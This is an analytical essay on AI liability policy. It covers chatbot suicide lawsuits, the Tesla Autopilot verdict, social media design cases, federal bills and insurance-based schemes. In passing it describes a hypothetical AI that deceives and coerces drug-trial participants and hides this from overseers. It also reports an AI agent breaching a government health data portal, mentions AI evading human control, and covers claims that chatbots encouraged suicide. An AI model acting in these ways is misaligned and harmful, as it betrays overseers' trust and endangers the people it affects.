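### What courts have decided about chatbots, cars and social media

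American courts have traditionally treated software as a service, which puts strict product liability out of reach. Megan Garcia's case was an early test of whether chatbots should be treated the same way. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots with invented personalities. That October she sued its maker, Character Technologies, claiming it had designed a dangerous product and failed to warn of the risks. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

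In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle, so no jury decided the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may follow the ruling but do not have to. Google was a defendant partly because Garcia alleged that it had supplied a component of the product, and the judge let that claim proceed too. Google's position resembles DuPont's. If many small companies build on a few firms' models and cannot pay for the harm they do, those few firms may stop supplying models for the riskiest uses.

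Small companies can run out of money. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported in October that Character.AI had gone bankrupt after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble earning revenue, so the lawsuits alone are not to blame. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company generally have to compete with its other creditors, which makes a later court victory worth less.

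Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT's design encouraged him to depend on it and that it discussed methods of suicide with him. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says Adam broke its terms of use. In December 2025, the lawyer Jamie Lanphear noted on a defence-side product-liability blog that no court had yet decided liability in the chatbot litigation. But OpenAI had introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. The timing fits Thierer's view that firms respond to lawsuits and bad publicity without waiting for a judgment.

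Parents have kept suing. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a North Carolina couple's lawsuit over Gemini, the Google chatbot on their 13-year-old daughter's school laptop.

A case against Tesla did reach a jury. In April 2019, a Model S using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver, crashed in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and given better warnings. In August 2025, more than six years after the crash, the jury held the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused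 to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The verdict does not bind other juries, but carmakers now know what such a design might cost.

The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, had already warned in 2017 that manufacturers would blame drivers for failing to take back control. It cited a federal study in which drivers needed 17 seconds on average to respond. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour covers more than a quarter of a mile in that time.

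The social media case *K.G.M. v. Meta* matters for AI because it concerned app design. A 20-year-old woman claimed that she had been addicted to Instagram and YouTube since childhood, and that endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations had damaged her mental health. In November 2025, a Los Angeles judge let a jury decide whether these features could cause harm apart from the videos and posts she saw. In March 2026, the jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million. The injury has no single date, but the harm she described had built up over much of her life. Because she won on negligence, the verdict does not settle whether an app is a product.

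In *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* (2026), written for Thierer's think tank, the R Street Institute, Fito Akinrinade argues that future plaintiffs may copy the case's approach of attacking design instead of content, even if an appeal court overturns the verdict. The danger is that lawyers will call every decision about ranking or presenting speech "design" to get around the First Amendment, including in cases about generative AI. This is a serious problem for chatbots because training shapes both how a model behaves and what it says. A court could still distinguish a missing age check from an opinion the chatbot expressed.

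The next Los Angeles trial was supposed to test similar claims. YouTube reached a confidential settlement about a month before it (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). Settlements can compensate people sooner, but they leave later courts with no ruling to follow, so the common law cannot adapt through them.

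Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts are too slow for AI and that the delay is already shaping the outcome. The Tesla case fits his argument, because the verdict came in 2025 for a car that crashed in 2019. Garcia got a ruling much faster, but only on whether her claims could go forward. So far, the evidence that courts are slow is stronger than the evidence that they are overwhelming AI companies with liability.

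### A statute that would widen liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want Congress to settle whether AI is a product. Their AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people, individually or as a class, could bring cases. Durbin and Hawley say in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* that the bill does not prescribe how companies must develop their systems. The bill is new legislation, which Thierer generally wants to avoid, but it works through the courts after the fact, as he generally prefers.

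Lanphear says the bill goes further than ordinary product law. A system that broke a relevant safety regulation would automatically count as defective, while obeying the regulation would only be evidence in the company's favour. Harm would include financial and reputational injury, and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior". If a developer were insolvent, a business using its AI system could have to pay instead. States could add stricter rules. Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass in this form. If it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

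The American Association for Justice endorsed the bill, but the R Street Institute opposes it. In *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, the institute mainly objects that developers would be liable under standards too vague to follow, so they would hold back useful products. It accepts liability when defective systems cause "tangible injuries", but not for every controversial output. That position would allow the Tesla verdict and perhaps Garcia's claim, but would exclude most suits over reputation or offensive behaviour.

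Looking beyond this one bill, the essay calls governing fast-moving technology through litigation an "institutional mismatch" and says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in tort costs goes to lawyers and administration. It says that frivolous claims get too far, but also that arbitration clauses and limits on class actions keep people with real injuries out of court. Both may be true, though they call for opposite reforms. R Street would prefer that industry write standards, with testing and documentation for high-risk systems, and that courts enforce them and punish serious misconduct. This is close to the "backstop" in Thierer's 2023 study, but he trusted judges much more in his 2014 book.

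### Contract instead of tort

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would also give tort a smaller role. In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, he calls relying on the status quo the riskiest course for AI developers, because judges could extend strict liability to AI without any legislature voting on it. This challenges Thierer's plan to let the tort system work before Congress steps in. Ball's argument implies that excessive liability might already have done harm by the time Congress recognized it.

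Ball thinks companies and their customers should usually divide foreseeable risks by contract. AI systems acting for each side could negotiate the terms in moments. A florist might get generous cover from the developer, while a hospital, where mistakes are more dangerous, would have to carry more of the risk itself. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and require developers to publish basic information about their models' safety and reliability. The scheme would shield companies that joined it from tort claims. Ball says it probably would not cover catastrophic risks on its own.

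A business customer could gain a lot from this, since it would know in advance what the developer would pay. People outside the contract are harder to protect. Ball suggests contracts could include compensation for them, but one reader replied that the main dispute over AI liability concerns injured people who never agreed to anything. Naibel Benavides had no contract with Tesla over the car that killed her. Consumers who click "agree" rarely get to negotiate, and children can usually cancel the contracts they make, so a contract would be a weak basis for settling cases like Garcia's or the Raines'.

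## What do advocates of precautionary regulation object, and how strong are the replies?

Most of Thierer's critics would still let people injured by AI sue, but they doubt that the threat of a lawsuit makes developers careful enough beforehand, especially when the possible harm is enormous. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave economists a way to assess that doubt by comparing liability with regulation on four points: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

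### Who knows more about the risk

Thierer's case is stronger if companies understand AI's risks better than officials do, because it then makes sense to let companies choose the precautions and make them pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ends by calling for advance regulation, but it accepts that the leading experts and the newest information are concentrated inside the companies. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) adds that regulators are good at enforcing safety practices that already work, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Having to pay for accidents gives companies a reason to work out how.

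Liability may also give a developer a reason not to test for dangers. As Ramakrishnan explains, records of safety tests can help a developer show that it took reasonable care, but they can also prove that it knew of a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. If the developer never ran the tests, a jury can still find it careless, but the injured person may struggle to show what the tests would have found. Ramakrishnan finds this most worrying for poorly understood risks, such as AI systems that evade human control or help people make biological weapons. The companies' knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them choose their own precautions, but not to let them decide whether to investigate and report.

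### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $100 million would halve that risk. The expected harm to society would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precaution is worth five times its price. But the firm cannot lose more than it has. Its own expected loss would fall only from $10 million to $5 million, so it does better by skipping the precaution. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about money will pay for a precaution only if

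B < ΔP × min(W, L)

where B is the cost of the precaution, ΔP the reduction in the probability of harm, L the size of the harm and W the firm's wealth. A firm whose wealth is smaller than the harm is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages.

In this example, the precaution becomes worth its cost to the firm once the firm has $200 billion to lose. Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth far more than that, so the objection applies mainly to smaller developers and to larger disasters. But much of an AI company's value lies in its expected profits, and a trillion-dollar disaster could wipe those out before a court awarded anything.

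Weil accepts the problem and wants to repair liability instead of replacing it. He proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for lesser accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. If the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion, so Weil would award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

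The award makes the developer bear the whole risk only if a lesser accident is certain to happen. If the chance of one was 1 in 10, the developer expected to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The court could correct for this by awarding $20 billion, but that would bankrupt the $10 billion firm. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if lesser accidents are unlikely. He also acknowledges that courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and resist awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. The ratio in his example is 200 to 1, while the punitive damages in the Autopilot case were less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

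Compulsory insurance would bring in a more cautious party before anything went wrong. But in the invented example, even $100 billion of cover would not be enough, because halving the risk would cut a fair premium by only $50 million. Weil would bar a developer from deploying a dangerous system unless it could buy insurance or show that it had enough capital of its own. He calls this "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. In effect, the developer would need an insurer's permission, which goes well beyond Thierer's hope that the insurance market will grow as lawsuits do. Weil also wants legislatures to set these rules, since courts may take too long.

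Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because strict liability takes no account of benefits to outsiders, such as when a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Weil replies that negligence is too narrow, since after a road accident courts ask whether the driver was texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can treat releasing a product as careless in itself, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling on selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. When a chatbot encourages suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that behaviour alone.

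He also argues that negligence works better when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, such a firm loses everything no matter how careful it was, but under negligence a careful firm may owe nothing. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. The table uses his costs and risks to calculate what the firm can expect to pay in total, in millions of dollars, assuming it knows what the court will require.

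| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of disaster | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence if advanced measures are enough | Total under negligence if the court requires comprehensive measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the firm chooses basic measures. Negligence improves on this if the court accepts advanced measures as reasonable care. But moving from advanced to comprehensive measures would cost $150 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm, so a court that applied Learned Hand's formula correctly would require comprehensive measures. The firm would then return to basic measures and accept the risk of bankruptcy. A regulator could insist on comprehensive measures if it knew enough to choose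 them.

Ramakrishnan himself concludes that no liability rule can solve the problem, and adds that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might take bigger risks to earn enough to survive. In 2024 he had argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because detailed rules were premature while highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought such capabilities were appearing. Thierer accepts that advance constraints may eventually become necessary, so he could follow the same reasoning and still keep after-the-fact liability as his default.

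### Harm that nobody reports

Liability also fails when the injured person never sues. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was. Some harms, such as interference in an election, are spread so widely that no individual has an injury to sue over.

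In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government could not have sued for about three months because it did not know about the breach. Even afterwards, minor effects would have justified only small damages. The breach mattered mostly as a warning, and a court cannot act on a warning until someone sues. Weil's punitive damages have the same limit because they also require an injured person to sue.

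Two state laws address part of this gap. The Paypers reports that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Both deadlines are much shorter than the delay in Australia, but a breach with minor effects might not have had to be reported. California's definition mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury or involve a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The reports also go to state officials, who would not necessarily tell a foreign government. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the companies the act covers.

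Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures let courts award extra damages against a developer that failed to discover or disclose the harm it caused, or that never hired independent investigators. These penalties would partly offset a developer's incentive not to look for harm or disclose it. But they would apply only after someone had found out about the harm and won a case.

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes dividing the regulation of AI among institutions. He considers courts best at deciding who is responsible after an accident, but they react to harm that has already happened and cannot build up technical expertise as a specialised agency can. A remedy after the fact may come too late if an AI system acts in ways its makers neither foresee nor control. Scherer would have a new agency certify AI systems, with limited liability for the makers of certified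 systems and strict liability for the makers of uncertified ones.

A developer could therefore still sell an uncertified product, which makes this plan easier to reconcile with permissionless innovation than a licensing requirement. The plan's weakness is that strict liability does little to deter firms with few assets, so the developers least able to pay for a disaster would have the least reason to seek certification.

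### What each system costs to run

Thierer's strongest argument against licensing proposals is that licensing burdens careful and careless developers alike, while courts become involved only when someone brings a claim. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025), for example, proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. Sharma argues that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies, but that was a fairer description in March 2025 than after the verdicts against Tesla, Meta and Google.

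Reporting rules are much less burdensome. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on preparing for it, by hiring experts, testing models and protecting whistleblowers. They want a broader federal whistleblower law because California's new protections cover only staff who work on catastrophic risks.

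Since liability and regulation fail for different reasons, using both can make sense. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that this is generally better than relying on either alone. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, makes the same case using the example of aviation, where manufacturers face both safety rules and lawsuits. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked Marcus, a cognitive scientist, why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus answered that lawsuits would be too slow, and in some ways slower than Congress, since litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

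Marcus accuses the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks of using liability as an argument against regulation. The criticism only partly applies to Thierer, who relies on agencies, recalls and existing statutes as well as courts. It does apply to his reluctance to add new duties for AI, because enforcing existing law more vigorously will not help where that law has a gap, such as over misinformation produced in bulk.

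### The exception for catastrophes

Winter and Bullock name Thierer as a leading advocate of leaving AI to the market. They share his suspicion of rules that try to predict technology, but they argue that his position depends on unstated doubts about how powerful AI will become. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons and rely on the courts to deal with any harm afterwards. If AI gains comparable military importance, they argue, it will need some regulation, and governments take years to acquire the expertise to regulate it.

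Thierer's 2016 book already makes an exception for this kind of danger, accepting "at least a light version of the precautionary principle" where innovations threaten "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". He mentions restrictions on uranium and bazookas. He also says precaution generally makes no sense for certain other harms, including those that are "highly improbable" or have an "unclear timeline". In *How Much Precaution Is Wise* (2019), a Technology Liberation Front blog post, Thierer says outright bans are justified when a risk is highly probable as well as immediate, irreversible and potentially catastrophic. He adds that the term "existential" risk is open to interpretation.

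The exception works against the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it works badly for the trillion-dollar example. A 1 in 1,000 risk seems too improbable to qualify. Yet Thierer also asks regulators to justify precaution with a benefit-cost analysis, and a $100 million measure that prevents $500 million of expected harm passes easily. His two tests therefore conflict for rare disasters, which liability also deters least. The requirement that harm be immediate creates a similar difficulty, since a government that waits until a danger is immediate may have no time to prepare.

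Thierer's recent writing concentrates on the most drastic proposals. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman called it an "unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech" in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026). They cited a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032 to show what was at stake, and pointed out that Sanders wanted to fund public programmes from the profits of an industry he proposed to hold back.

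These objections are serious when applied to an indefinite pause, but much weaker against incident reports or independent audits, which would not affect most of that investment. Winter and Bullock also oppose a moratorium on AI development, so defeating the Sanders-Casar bill would not answer their arguments.

### Would preemption leave state courts alone?

Thierer objects to a patchwork of state AI rules and wants Congress to override them, which is called preemption. In June 2026, news reports described a possible White House deal that would combine some preemption with new online safety laws. Josh Withrow and Thierer opposed it in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption that would leave existing state regulations in place and add federal ones.

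But American tort law is also mostly state law. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI developers' liability, as they already do over whether gun manufacturers must pay for mass shootings. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, considers these differences less troublesome than differences between state statutes, because negligence has the same basic elements everywhere and strict liability gives companies no list of local requirements to follow. He is right that liability involves less paperwork, but a large verdict in one state can still push a company to redesign a product it sells in all of them.

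Thierer's scheme depends on state tort claims, because courts could hardly serve as a backstop without them. Whether those claims would survive federal preemption would depend largely on its wording. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on conflicting state boat-safety laws and regulations did not bar tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that a ban on additional state "requirements" did bar such claims over medical devices that federal regulators had approved. A clause that protected generally applicable law would probably save an ordinary negligence suit over a chatbot, but it might not save a statute such as Rhode Island's proposed S0358, which would create liability specifically for AI.

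Winter and Bullock also want the federal government to take the lead eventually, but they object to preemption before Congress has decided what should replace the state laws. They criticise a 2025 proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing AI regulations, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it might be slow to replace the state laws or correct a mistake.

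Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies are using talk of catastrophe to escape ordinary law. She says they have asked for preemption, an antitrust exemption and their own regulator, which they could control more easily than many separate courts and state attorneys general. She wants to strengthen liability and add safety laws. Her claim that investors will refuse to fund products with a high risk of liability is too optimistic about rare disasters, because shareholders can lose only what they invested.

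Thierer also opposes a special AI regulator and shares some of Teachout's confidence in existing law. Her charge fits him better on preemption and on the vaccine-style fund he would consider if lawsuits became excessive, because either could take away the right to sue that his own scheme relies on.
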